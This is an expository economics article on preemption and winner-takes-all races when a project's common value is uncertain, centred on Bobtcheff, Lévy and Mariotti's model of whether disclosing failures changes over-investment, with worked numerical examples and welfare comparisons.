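# Preemption and over-investment in winner-takes-all races with common-value uncertainty, and the effect of disclosure

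## What a preemption race is, and what counts as investing too much or too little

A preemption race is a contest in which each firm chooses when to invest and the first to move takes all or most of the reward. Companies race this way for patents and new markets, and scientists race for priority of discovery. In a winner-takes-all race, only the first to invest earns anything. Economists have studied these contests since the 1960s because rivalry can push firms to invest long before it makes sense to. When no firm knows whether the project is any good, each also has a reason to wait and learn, from its own research and from watching the others, and a reason to keep what it learns to itself. Whether making firms publish their findings would help depends on how the pressure to hurry and the wish to learn interact.

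### A race with nothing to learn

Suppose everyone understands a project perfectly. The prize is worth 100, and the interest rate is 5%. Investing t years from now costs 150e^(−0.1t), so the cost starts at 150 and falls at a rate of 10% a year as the technology gets cheaper. Nobody would invest today, because they would lose 50. How long should a firm wait?

A firm with no rival weighs the money it saves by waiting against the interest it loses by delaying its profit. In the early years the saving is larger. The two are equal after about 15 years, when the cost has fallen to 33.3. Waiting then saves 3.33 a year (10% of the cost) and loses 3.33 a year (5% of a profit of 66.7). The firm invests at that point, and the present value of its profit is about 31.

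| Year of investment | Cost at that date | Profit at that date | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111.1 | −11.1 | −9.6 |
| 4.05 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 82.3 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| 15.04 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 79.7 | 29.3 |

Suppose there is a second, identical firm, and the first to invest takes the whole prize. If both pick the same date, a coin toss decides which of them invests, and the other pays nothing. If both plan on year 15, each has an even chance of gaining 31, which is worth about 16. A firm that moves one day earlier gets almost the full 31 for certain, but its rival can work this out too and plan to invest a day before that. The first to invest would still gain 27 at year 10 and 13 at year 6, so undercutting remains profitable. It stops being profitable only after about four years, when investing costs 100, as much as the prize is worth,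 and leaves no profit. Both firms plan to invest then, because waiting longer would lose the prize to the rival and investing sooner would cost more than 100.

Competition brings investment forward until the expected profit from winning is gone, which economists call rent dissipation. In today's money, receiving the prize eleven years sooner adds about 34.5 to its value, but paying 100 after four years instead of 33.3 after fifteen adds about 66 to the cost. The net loss of about 31 is the profit the lone firm would have made, and nobody else receives it.

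Barzel made this argument about inventions in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968), and Haddock applied it to land in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), with figures adapted from Barzel's. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the settled East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn 200 in some future year t, 10 less for each year before it and 10 more for each year after. The sensible plan is to stay East until year t and then move. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, someone will accept 190 in the year before t to secure the later gains, and someone else will accept 180 the year before that. At a 10% discount rate, someone settles the plot ten years early. The settler's losses up to year t then total 1,100 in year-t money, exactly the value of the later surplus over earnings in the East.

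Haddock distinguishes this waste from the effect of a new firm entering a monopolised market. The entrant also hurts the incumbent, but buyers gain more than the incumbent loses. In a race for unclaimed property, the extra effort only uses up resources that had a better use elsewhere.

Most economists now start from the model of preemption in Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Two firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and the slower firm can still adopt it later, for a smaller gain. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) still calls this the canonical model of preemption, and contrasts it with the war of attrition, in which each player wants the other to give up and the prize goes to whoever lasts longer.

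*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) compares, for each date, what a firm gets by adopting first on that date with what it gets by letting its rival adopt first and then adopting at its own best moment. Very early on, leading is worse than following because adoption costs so much. Once leading becomes better, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. This moves the first adoption earlier, to the date at which leading and following are worth the same. The winner therefore ends up no better off than the loser, a result called "rent equalization". In a winner-takes-all race the loser gets nothing, so the winner's net gain is also zero.

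The argument assumes that firms can react to each other instantly. Steg checked whether the result is an artifact of this assumption by modeling firms that can move only on set dates. As those dates get closer together, the game's only symmetric equilibrium approaches the outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole described.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that rents need not equalize when there are more than two firms. They also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, two firms can both wait and adopt together at a late date, because this is worth at least as much to each as the best it could do by adopting first. Winner-takes-all competition rules out this outcome. In the worked example, waiting together until year 15 is worth 16 to each firm, while preempting is worth 31.

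A government can stop such a race by selling the title in advance. Haddock points out that the United States more or less does this with mineral rights on its continental shelf. Firms then compete with money instead of time, the price rises to the expected value of the surplus, and the buyer can wait for the right date because it no longer has rivals. This works well where people can specify what is for sale. Companies bidding for a stretch of seabed know exactly where it is, even though they do not know what is under it.

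### When nobody knows what the project is worth

When a project has a common value, it is either good for every firm or bad for every firm, so each firm can learn from the others' evidence. The standard example is an oil tract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), written for Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson's Nobel prize, describes companies that each hire experts to run seismic tests on the same unexplored area. Each company gets an imperfect estimate and would probably revise it after seeing a competitor's results.

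If the value were private, a competitor would have no reason to revise her estimate of it after seeing what her rivals do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account, *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where a bidder can't learn how much she would enjoy the evening from another bidder's enthusiasm. Most real projects have both common and private values. For a company bidding on natural gas, the size of the reservoir is a common value, while the cost of extracting the gas is private because it depends on the company's own technology.

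The common part can be very uncertain. Wilson, who worked with oil companies on their bids, told Stanford News (2020) that he "had no idea how bad their information was" until he saw it from the inside.

A firm should revise its beliefs by Bayesian updating, which combines the odds before the evidence with how likely that evidence would be from a good project and from a bad one. Suppose half of all tracts of a certain kind are good, and that every good tract passes a test but only half of the bad ones do. Out of 100 tracts, 50 good ones and 25 bad ones will pass, so a firm whose tract passes should raise its estimate of the chance that the tract is good from 50% to 67%. If it learns that a rival's independent test of the same tract also found nothing wrong, the estimate rises to 80%. If the rival's test showed that the tract is bad, the estimate falls to zero. In models of these races, such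 conclusive bad evidence is called a failure.

Test results are usually secret, so a firm sees what its rivals do but has to guess what they know. This can lead to the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) recounts how the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell noticed in the early 1970s that companies winning US oil leases were getting oddly poor returns. The highest bid came from the company with the most optimistic estimate, while the truth was probably nearer the average. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which models takeover bids, states that winning is bad news about the target when bidders share a common value and hold private signals of it. The curse does not arise with independent private values.

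In a race there are no bids to compare, but a firm that finds itself first must still ask why its rivals haven't moved. They may have been slower, or they may have found a failure, said nothing and dropped out. Because of this second possibility, being first is bad news about the project. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) call this the winner's curse of a race in *Information disclosure in preemption races*. The curse would vanish if every failure became public immediately, since winning would be a matter of luck.

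In most of the theory, the "winner's curse" is an inference that a sensible firm makes beforehand and acts on, although people often use the term for the mistake of overpaying. Wilson showed that careful bidders in an auction bid below their best estimate, and by more when the uncertainty is greater. In a race, the equivalent precaution is to wait to gain more confidence from one's own tests, so the winner's curse reduces the incentive to rush to be first.

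Auctions also offer some evidence of what disclosure can do. In an English auction, the price rises and bidders learn from seeing one another drop out. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, so bidders learn nothing from one another before the sale ends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports Milgrom's finding that the winner's curse is a bigger problem in the Dutch format and that final prices are lower. He also showed that sellers benefit from giving bidders as much information as possible, since more confident bidders pay more. That conclusion does not apply directly to races, because more confidence makes racers move sooner and no seller collects what they give up by doing so.

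### Two ways in which one firm affects another

An externality is an effect of a firm's decision on others that the firm does not take into account. Races with an unknown common value have two, and Bobtcheff and colleagues build their model around them.

The payoff externality is that moving first takes the prize from everyone else. A firm deciding whether to invest a year sooner considers how much this would raise its own chance of winning, but not how much it would lower its rivals' chances. This leads firms to invest earlier, as in the worked example.

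An information externality arises when a firm reveals information to others by acting, waiting or quitting. A firm that adopts a new technology first shows others whether it works, but receives nothing in return for that information. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) describe how, without a race, information from early adopters benefits only those who choose later, so people adopt more slowly than would be best for society, and learning slows too.

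A rival's exit has two opposing effects on the remaining firm. The firm has one fewer competitor, which makes the project more attractive, but it also has reason to suspect that the rival found something wrong. Whether it should continue or give up depends on which effect is larger, and that varies with how much the exit reveals.

### Too much or too little, compared with what

Judging whether a given investment date is too early requires a benchmark. The usual one is a planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who sets investment dates to maximise total welfare. Over-investment and under-investment are departures from the planner's choice.

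Whether firms over-invest depends on which costs and benefits the planner counts. In the worked example, the planner would wait 15 years, as the lone firm does, because the example sets society's whole gain at 100, the same amount the firm can collect. If the project is worth 200 to society while the firm can still collect only 100, the planner invests after about 8 years. At 300 the planner invests after about 4 years, as firms do in the race, and above 300 even the race is too slow. Harm to outsiders is a reason to invest later. Bobtcheff and colleagues note that a planner who minds failed projects more than the firms do would prefer to delay investment.

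Over-investment can mean three different things, and it is worth keeping them apart because a policy may cure one and leave the others alone.

One form of over-investment is investing too early in a project that deserves investment at some point. Barzel's inventions and Haddock's farm are examples. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competing researchers also tackle good problems too soon. In its model, the rush into high-return areas is so wasteful that the total value of research is no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that gets solved. Bloch, Fabrizi and Lippert find that two firms also enter a market too early when they are unsure of the cost of entry and receive signals about it, whether private or public.

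Firms can also over-invest by taking on too many bad projects, which can happen only under uncertainty. Say a good project pays 100, a bad one pays nothing, and either costs 70. A firm breaks even once it is 70% sure that the project is good, and a race can drive firms to invest at just that point. Three in ten of their projects will then be bad. If a planner waited for 90% confidence, one in ten would be bad. Investing earlier often means more bad projects, because firms have less time to gather evidence. But firms that pool their test results may reach 70% sooner, and then they invest earlier without raising the share of bad projects.

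The last is duplicated cost, when several firms pay for the same discovery. The worked example avoided this by using a coin toss, but it matters in research races, where every laboratory pays for its own research whether or not it wins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the literature on these races to models from around 1980 in which a firm chooses once how much to invest in research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) used one such model in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* and found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum.

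Some duplication is useful, because two laboratories are more likely to succeed than one. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts this but still finds that competition can produce too much duplication. In Das and Klein's *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (2020), two firms share the same belief about a promising new method, and they duplicate too much effort unless they are equally able to exploit the method or there is no patent protection. Das and Klein compare the firms with a cartel of the two, which is a narrower standard than a social planner because it leaves out everyone else.

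Firms may under-invest by investing too late, as Knoepfle and Salmi's adopters do while they wait for somebody else to go first. Lack of rivalry can also delay investment. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, in *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, find that a monopoly makes technical progress slower than is efficient, while competition for patents can, under some conditions, make it too fast.

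Firms may also take up too few good projects. A company that knows it has worse information than its competitors may bid very low for an oil tract or not bid, and if every company is wary enough, a good tract can sit undrilled. Attempts to prevent racing can also go too far. Haddock imagines a fifteenth-century monarch who announces that any newly discovered land will go straight to public auction, or that the discoverer's title will expire immediately. Nobody would race to claim land too early, but hardly anyone would look for it. Haddock's answer for inventions is a patent that expires. It still rewards the search, but because the reward is smaller than the invention's whole future value, the race starts later than it would if the patent lasted forever.

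## A race in which each firm may privately learn that the project is bad

Bobtcheff and colleagues (RAND Journal of Economics, 2025) found that in a winner-takes-all race between identical firms, disclosing failures to rivals makes no difference to total profit. Disclosure helps firms learn faster, but they respond by investing sooner, which cancels the whole benefit.

### The rules of the race

Each of n firms is considering the same project. The project is good with probability p0 and bad otherwise, and no firm knows which. Investing costs I and is irreversible. The first firm to invest earns 1 if the project is good and nothing if it is bad, and the others earn nothing either way. The cost I lies between p0 and 1, so a firm that invested straight away would lose money on average, but a firm that knew the project was good would make a profit. Firms discount future revenues and costs at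 rate r.

Each firm tests the project for free until it invests. Only a bad project can fail a test, and each firm testing one finds a failure at a random time, with a constant hazard rate λ. This rate is the chance per unit of time of a failure, given none so far. One firm's failure on a bad project doesn't make another's come sooner. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021), an earlier version of the article, gives as examples of failures a counterexample to a theorem and a side effect that keeps a drug off the market.

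The probability that a firm testing a bad project has still found nothing by date t is q = e^(−λt). This probability falls over time, so a firm that keeps finding nothing grows more confident that the project is good, but never certain. The results would also hold if tests could prove a project good, as long as conclusive results came more often from bad projects than from good ones.

A firm that finds a failure gives up. Its rivals hear about the failure immediately with probability x, called the publicity of signals, and then give up too. Otherwise they never hear about it. x is high for drug companies, which have to report their trial results, and low for academics, who seldom know whether a colleague is still working on an unpublished project or has abandoned it. Firms see immediately when a rival invests. As in the earlier worked example, a random draw settles ties and only the winner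 pays.

The numbers below are for two firms with p0 = 0.5, I = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, the values Bobtcheff and colleagues use in their illustration. If the unit of time is a year, a firm testing a bad project has a 55% chance of finding a failure in the first year.

### What a firm learns by winning

Take a date before anyone could have invested, and a firm that has found no failure and heard of none. If the project is good, this was bound to happen. If it is bad, the firm's own tests must have missed the problem, which has probability q. Each rival must also have either found nothing, with probability q, or found a failure and kept it secret, with probability (1−x)(1−q). The two add up to 1−x+xq. By Bayes' rule, the firm's belief that the project is good is

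p = p0 / [p0 + (1−p0) × q × (1−x+xq)^(n−1)]

Investing breaks even when a firm's belief p equals I, here 70%, and would lose money any earlier. Under full disclosure, a firm learns as much from its rival's tests as from its own, and its belief reaches 70% after 0.53 years. Under full secrecy, it learns only from its own tests and takes twice as long, 1.06 years.

Once a rival might be ready to invest, a firm faces the winner's curse. Suppose that under secrecy two firms, A and B, both plan to invest after 1.06 years unless they find a failure. Out of 1,000 projects, 500 are good. Both firms try to invest in all of these, and A wins the draw for 250. By this date A has also found failures in 286 of the 500 bad projects, but it tries to invest in the other 214. B has secretly given up on 122 of those, so A gets them all, and A wins the draw for half of the remaining 92. A therefore invests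 in 250 good projects and 168 bad ones. Only 60% of its investments are good, although it was 70% confident in each project just before the draw, and at a cost of 0.7 each it loses money.

When two firms plan to invest on the same date, the winner's belief is

p = ½p0 / [½p0 + (1−p0) × q × (½q + (1−x)(1−q))]

The winner's curse comes from the term (1−x)(1−q), the chance that the rival has secretly dropped out of a bad project. This term has no factor of ½ because A doesn't need to win a draw against a firm that has left. Under full disclosure the term is zero and the factors of ½ cancel, so the curse disappears.

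### Why firms cannot settle on a date

A and B could both wait until winning a tie no longer loses money, which takes 1.76 years in the example under secrecy. But a firm that moved slightly earlier would avoid a tie, and so avoid the winner's curse. It would be 80% confident in the project instead of 70%, and expect to make 0.065 per race before discounting instead of nothing. Either firm could gain this way, so waiting 1.76 years can't be an equilibrium either.

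This rules out any shared date, because the winner's belief always drops when the other firm plans to move. The firms also cannot agree that one of them goes first on a known date. If that firm expected a profit, the other would move just ahead of it. If it expected just to break even, it would do better to wait a little longer to learn more, since the other firm would not be about to overtake it. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that when x is below 1, no equilibrium exists in which every firm picks a definite date.

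Such an equilibrium exists under full disclosure. Both firms plan to invest after 0.53 years and expect zero profit. Neither gains by changing its date, for the same reasons as in a race with nothing to learn. With more than two firms, at least two must plan to invest at the break-even date, and the rest may plan to invest later or not at all.

When some failures stay secret, firms have to use a mixed strategy, choosing a date at random before the race and investing on it if they have seen nothing by then. With two firms, the probability that each has chosen a date no later than t is

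F(t) = 1 − e^(−λ(t−t0)) × [(k − e^(−2λt0)) / (k − e^(−2λt))]^((1+x)/2)

where t0 is the first date at which investing breaks even, and k = p0(1−I) / [(1−p0)I], or 3/7 in the example.

The formula follows from requiring a firm to be equally willing to invest on any date from t0 on, which means its belief must stay at exactly I. A firm's own clean tests raise its belief over time, but its rival's continued inactivity lowers it, because a rival with no bad news would probably have invested by now. F is the pattern of investment that makes these two effects cancel. Under secrecy, for instance, there is an even chance that the rival planned to invest within 1.68 years. A firm that reaches that date would be 79% confident from its own tests alone, but its rival's inactivity lowers this to 70%.

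The possible investment dates have no upper limit. If there were a last date on which a firm might invest, a rival that waited until then could win only if the firm had secretly dropped out after learning that the project was bad, so the rival would be certain to make a loss.

With n > 2 firms, there is an equilibrium for each k from 2 to n in which k firms invest according to the same distribution and the others never invest. The firms that never invest still test the project, and their failures may become public. The symmetric equilibrium, in which all n firms compete, seems the most natural, and the results below for more than two firms refer to it.

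### Why nobody makes a profit

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms lose the gain from moving first because everyone knows what the technology is worth and can race for it. Bobtcheff and colleagues study firms that may know different things, and show that a firm can't profit from what it knows when the firms are identical.

In outline, suppose that firm A makes a profit, and consider the last date on which it might invest. Any rival planning to move after that date can win only if A has found a failure, so it can't expect to make money. The rivals must plan, with some probability, to move that late or not at all. Otherwise A, investing on its last date, could win only against rivals that had found a failure, and it would lose money. A firm that randomises must expect the same profit from every plan it might choose, so all of A's rivals expect zero.

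Until the earliest date on which A might invest, its inactivity gives its rivals no reason to doubt the project, because A was never going to move sooner. On that date, they are at least as confident in the project as A is. If A could profit by investing then, so could they, by investing then or just before. This contradicts the finding that they make no profit, so A can't make one either.

The same reasoning explains why the race begins at t0. A firm that moved earlier would make a loss, and if every firm waited until later, one of them could profit by moving before the rest.

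### How secrecy delays investment

Firms invest earlier when more failures become public, as the table shows for the two-firm example. The median covers only races in which at least one firm invests.

| Publicity x | Earliest possible investment (years) | Median first investment (years) | Chance that someone invests | Chance that a bad project gets funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full secrecy) | 1.06 | 1.34 | 71% | 43% |
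| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 71% | 43% |
| 1 (full disclosure) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 71% | 43% |

Disclosure also concentrates investment in a shorter period. Under secrecy, each firm's planned investment date arrives at a hazard rate of 1.4 a year when the race opens. At x = 0.8, this opening rate is 12.4 a year. As x approaches 1, the planned dates converge on 0.53 years.

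Bobtcheff and colleagues trace the delay partly to slower learning. A firm that doesn't hear about its rival's failures would take longer to reach any given level of confidence even without a race. The firm also has less reason to hurry if it expects its rival to move later, and the winner's curse makes it more cautious.

To show that the winner's curse matters by itself, they compare secrecy with a version of full disclosure in which each firm's failures arrive half as fast. A firm then learns as much from the two public sets of tests as it would from its own secret tests at the full rate. In the example, the firms that disclose now invest after 1.06 years. The secretive firms invest after 1.06 years at the earliest, and half of their first investments come after 1.34 years.

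More competitors usually make a race faster, and they do so here under full disclosure, but under full secrecy they delay investment. With ten firms and full disclosure, each firm can learn from ten sets of tests, and investment happens after 0.11 years. With ten firms and full secrecy, nobody can invest profitably before 1.06 years, the same as with two firms, but the median first investment comes later, at 1.57 years. A firm considering investing first has more reason to worry that a rival has privately learned the project is bad when it has nine silent rivals than when it has one.

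All of this assumes that firms hide failures but can't hide investment. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies a race between two firms in which investment is hidden too. For example, a company might begin preparing to enter a market without its competitor noticing until it is too late to turn back. Since a firm never sees whether its rival has moved, it can't infer anything from the rival's inactivity, so no winner's curse slows it down. It may also have already lost the race without knowing. Bai finds that firms face more pressure to move first than in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, and gather less information.

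Bai's firms also pay for their tests, and in the main version the second to invest still makes some money from a good project, so the two models differ in more than what firms can see. Still, when investment is hidden and firms start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they choose at random between investing immediately and giving up, without running any tests. This equilibrium exists even if the tests are free, because time spent testing gives the rival a chance to get ahead. The result that secrecy delays investment therefore applies to secrecy about failures, and secrecy about investment can instead make firms invest sooner.

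### Why disclosure leaves welfare unchanged

The last two columns of the table are the same in every row, and we can calculate them without knowing when anybody invests. Any firm that invests is exactly 70% confident that the project is good, so 70% of funded projects must be good. Firms eventually fund every good project, because they never find a reason to stop pursuing one. Out of 100 projects, the 50 good ones are therefore 70% of those funded, so firms fund about 71 in total. The other 21 or so are bad, which is 43% of the 50 bad projects.

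In general, the chance that someone invests is p0/I, and the chance that a bad project gets funded is p0(1−I) / [(1−p0)I]. Neither depends on publicity, the number of firms or the interest rate. Total profit doesn't depend on them either, and is zero because firms invest only when they expect to break even.

Bobtcheff and colleagues call this their irrelevance result. The information still has value. If a new rule made every failure public and both firms in the example still waited 1.06 years, they would fund only 18% of bad projects and be 84% confident in those they did fund. But each would then try to fund earlier than the other, until their confidence fell back to 70%. At that point, the loss from shorter testing would exactly offset the gain from seeing each other's results.

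If a regulator required disclosure, the success rate of funded projects would not change, but firms would fund both good and bad projects sooner. In both races, firms invest too early and in too many bad projects, compared with what they would do if they could cooperate. Disclosure makes them invest even earlier in calendar time but does not change the over-investment in bad projects.

The result holds only if the firms are identical, the loser gets nothing, and welfare includes the same gains and losses as the firms' profits. If firms disclose at different rates, or the loser gets something, some profit remains and the amount of disclosure matters.

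The model also leaves out the most familiar argument for publishing failures, that it stops others from wasting money on the same bad project. A firm that hasn't heard about its rival's failure keeps testing a worthless project, but tests cost nothing in the model. Firms don't duplicate the investment either, because the others stay out once one has invested, and the random draw settles ties. Under full disclosure, both firms in the example try to invest after 0.53 years. If both had to pay, they would spend 1.4 in total to compete for a single prize worth at most 1.

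Models of preemption need a rule for ties. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) points out that without one, even simple models with no uncertainty may have no equilibrium, and uses a rule that gives each firm what it would have earned by letting the other go first. The choice of rule affects what a model can show about waste. *Preemption Games with Private Information* counts the cost of duplication and weighs it against the effects of preemption. Where testing is expensive, as it is for a new drug, disclosure could save a good deal of money that Bobtcheff and colleagues' model doesn't count.

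### What firms could gain by waiting

To see how much the race costs, take a planner who counts only the firms' profits and can't make them reveal what they know. On the chosen date, any firm that hasn't found or heard of a failure tries to invest. The chance that someone then funds a bad project is

(1−x+xq)^n − (1−x)^n × (1−q)^n

The first part is the chance that no failure has become public. The second subtracts the chance that every firm has secretly found a failure, in which case nobody invests. In the February 2025 working paper by Bobtcheff and colleagues, the first bracket is (1−x+q), with an x missing. This looks like a misprint, because with two firms under secrecy the probability would be 4 at the start of the race.

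With the x restored and an interest rate of 10% a year, the planner in the two-firm example would make firms wait several times longer than they do in the race. A firm with no rivals would also wait much longer.

| Who decides | Date of investment (years) | Value today | Chance that a bad project gets funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing, at any level of publicity | from 0.53 or later | 0 | 43% |
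| One firm with no rival | 3.81 | 0.091 | 4.8% |
| Planner with two firms, full secrecy | 4.64 | 0.084 | 4.8% |
| Planner with two firms, full disclosure | 2.30 | 0.112 | 2.5% |

Without a race, disclosure lets the planner invest more than two years sooner than under secrecy while still funding about half as many bad projects. The planner keeps this benefit because no firm can use the extra information to rush ahead, whereas in the race preemption makes disclosure worthless.

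Bobtcheff and colleagues state that the planner's value rises with the number of firms as well as with publicity, but the table shows an exception. Under secrecy, adding a second firm lowers the value from 0.091 to 0.084, and it helps only if x is above one half. This is because the planner lets any firm without bad news invest. If failures are secret, investment in a bad project is avoided only when both firms have found the problem, so a second firm mostly adds another chance to make the mistake. A planner could avoid this by naming one of the two in advance as the only firm allowed to invest. That would bring the value under secrecy back to 0.091, which is still below the 0.112 with disclosure.

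### When failure costs society more than it costs the firm

So far the planner has considered only the firms' profits, but society may have more at stake. Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of a drug that turns out to be ineffective or harmful. The company loses its investment, but patients may also suffer side effects, and a public health insurer may have paid for the treatment. Success can also be worth more to society than to the company, as with a vaccine that protects people who never buy it.

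Say the planner gains W_S when firms fund a good project and loses W_F when they fund a bad one. Since firms always invest with confidence I, the planner's total payoff from the race is

[I × W_S − (1−I) × W_F] × (the present value of receiving 1 when somebody first invests)

The bracket is the value of an average investment to the planner. Disclosure changes only the second part, which is larger when investment comes sooner. Because disclosure brings investment forward, a planner prefers it if they think the average investment is worthwhile, and prefers secrecy if they think it does more harm than good. The planner is indifferent when W_S/W_F equals (1−I)/I, the ratio of the firm's own gain from success to its loss from failure.

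Suppose that in the example each funded bad project also does harm worth 1 to people outside the race. The planner still gains 0.3 from a good project but now loses 1.7 from a bad one, and would invest only if at least 85% confident that the project is good. The firms ignore the harm and invest at 70%, so each investment makes society worse off by 0.30 on average. At an interest rate of 10%, the race is worth −0.203 to the planner under full disclosure and −0.184 under full secrecy. If instead a good project brought outsiders an extra benefit of 1 and a bad one did no extra harm, the race would be worth 0.47 under disclosure and 0.43 under secrecy.

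Bobtcheff and colleagues see the first of these cases as a possible argument against mandatory disclosure, when the planner mainly wants to avoid investment in bad projects. In this model, secrecy delays the harm from bad projects but doesn't prevent any bad investments. Firms fund 43% of bad projects under either regime, and the harm is the same size when it comes. The planner prefers secrecy only because the harm comes about a year later on average, and a 10% interest rate makes later harm count for less. With no discounting, the race is worth −0.214 under both regimes and the planner has no preference, as Bobtcheff and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version of the article.

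How persuasive this is depends on why one discounts. A delay is valuable if people can use the time, say to develop a treatment for the side effect or buy insurance, but they do neither in the model. Someone who thinks an injury next year is as bad as the same injury this year has no reason here to prefer secrecy.

With ten firms, the race in the harmful case is worth −0.212 under disclosure and −0.178 under secrecy, a gap nearly twice as wide as with two firms. Bobtcheff and colleagues take this to mean that choosing the right level of disclosure matters more when competition is fierce. The whole gap still comes from timing, because disclosure speeds up a crowded race while secrecy slows it down.

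Even for a planner who discounts, secrecy is attractive only if the planner can neither stop the race nor slow it down in any other way. If the average investment does more harm than good, cancelling the race would be worth 0, which is better than −0.184. If the planner could set the date instead, disclosure would again be the better policy. In the harmful case with full disclosure, the planner would have the two firms wait 2.85 years, for a value of 0.106. Relying on one chosen firm's secret tests would mean waiting 4.91 years for a value of 0.082.

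The harm in this example falls entirely on outsiders, so it doesn't affect what the firms do. It does in models of AI races where one developer's disaster also hurts its rivals, because each firm then has a self-interested reason to want the others to be careful.

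## Disclosure when firms differ or when second place pays

Disclosure leaves total profit unchanged when firms are identical and the loser gets nothing. In the second half of their article, Bobtcheff and colleagues drop both conditions for a race between two firms.

Firm 1's failures become public with probability x1 and firm 2's with probability x2 ≥ x1. If the project is good, the loser of the race earns L, which ranges from 0 (winner-takes-all) to 1−I (losing pays as much as winning). Few real races are winner-takes-all. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite an estimate that scooped papers in molecular biology receive only 20% fewer citations. A firm that discloses a failure receives a reward D. The interest rate is zero, so the only disadvantage of waiting is the risk of losing the race.

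The examples below use p0 = 0.5, I = 0.6 and the same failure arrival rate as before, λ = 0.8. The project costs slightly less than the earlier one, so firms are keener to win.

### How secrecy earns a profit

Suppose L and D are zero, firm 1 never discloses and firm 2 always does. Firm 1 then learns from both firms' tests, while firm 2 learns only from its own. As long as no failure occurs, firm 1 is therefore more confident.

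The open firm cannot break even until it is 60% confident, which takes 0.51 years. The secretive firm reaches that point after 0.25 years, but investing then would only break even, so it does better to keep testing while its rival is not yet a threat. By the time the open firm is 60% confident, the secretive firm is 69% confident. If it invests then, it pays 0.6 for something worth 0.69 on average. It has a 72% chance of getting that far without learning of a failure, so its expected profit is 0.067, while the open firm's is zero.

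Bobtcheff and colleagues compare this to a price war between two firms with different costs, in which the lower-cost firm charges just under its rival's cost and keeps the difference as profit. In the race, the secretive firm has the advantage because it learns faster.

The firms still have to randomise. If the secretive firm always invested after 0.51 years, the open firm would treat any later silence as proof that the project was bad, and would never invest. The secretive firm would then have no rival and would want to wait longer. In equilibrium, both firms choose their investment dates at random from 0.51 years on, and one time in three the open firm plans not to invest at all.

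In general, the secretive firm earns this much more than it would by letting its rival win:

(x2 − x1) × (1−p0) × I × q(1−q)

Here q is the chance that a firm testing a bad project has still found nothing when the open firm first becomes a threat. It solves q(1−x1+x1q) = p0(1−I−L) / [(1−p0)I], and is 2/3 in the example. On a bad project, q(1−q) is the chance that the secretive firm has missed the problem and its rival has found it. Hearing about the problem then saves the secretive firm the cost I. The secretive firm gains an advantage only to the extent that it hears more than it reveals, which is why the formula contains x2 − x1.

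### One firm open, the other silent

Welfare is the two firms' profits minus any rewards the planner pays them. With L = 0, it is zero when the firms disclose at equal rates and 0.067 when only one discloses. The gain comes from avoiding bad projects. At least one firm funds every good project in either case, but the share of bad projects funded falls from 67% to 44%. A planner who could set the date would do much better. At a zero interest rate, the planner could wait until tests had exposed nearly every bad project and achieve a value close to 0.2.

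Welfare rises with x2, because the secretive firm learns faster. It falls with x1, because the gap between the firms narrows and the open firm learns faster, becoming a threat sooner. Welfare is therefore highest when one firm discloses everything and the other nothing.

As Bobtcheff and colleagues point out, the ideal policy would encourage one firm to disclose and deter the other. A legislature seems unlikely to enact such a policy. The firm that shares nothing would also get the whole gain, so the other firm would need some other reason to disclose.

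### Paying for failures

A planner could provide that reason by paying for disclosed failures. In this version of the model, the planner sets D, then the two firms publicly and simultaneously commit to their disclosure rates, and then the race begins.

Bobtcheff and colleagues showed in the 2021 version that such a reward delays investment by a firm with no rival but does not directly slow a race. A firm with no rival waits longer because, if it keeps testing, it might find a failure and get paid for it. Racing firms invest as soon as they are indifferent between winning and losing, and the reward does not change that date. It affects the race only by changing how much firms disclose.

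With D = 0.067 and no payoff for second place, a firm's expected profit depends on the two disclosure policies as follows.

| | Rival discloses everything | Rival discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm discloses everything | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Firm discloses nothing | 0.067 | 0 |

A firm that discloses collects the reward whenever the project is bad, which is half the time, and makes nothing from the race itself. A firm that stays silent makes 0.067 if its rival discloses and nothing otherwise. If the rival is equally likely to do either, both policies are worth 0.033 and the firm is indifferent between them. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore discloses with probability one half. The firms end up with different policies half the time, which is worth 0.067, so expected welfare is 0.033.

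No other subsidy does better in that equilibrium. Neither firm discloses without a subsidy, and both always disclose if it is 0.133 or more. Welfare is zero in both cases because the firms end up alike. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that the best subsidy always makes firms disclose half their failures on average, although when L is larger, firms may also choose disclosure rates between none and all.

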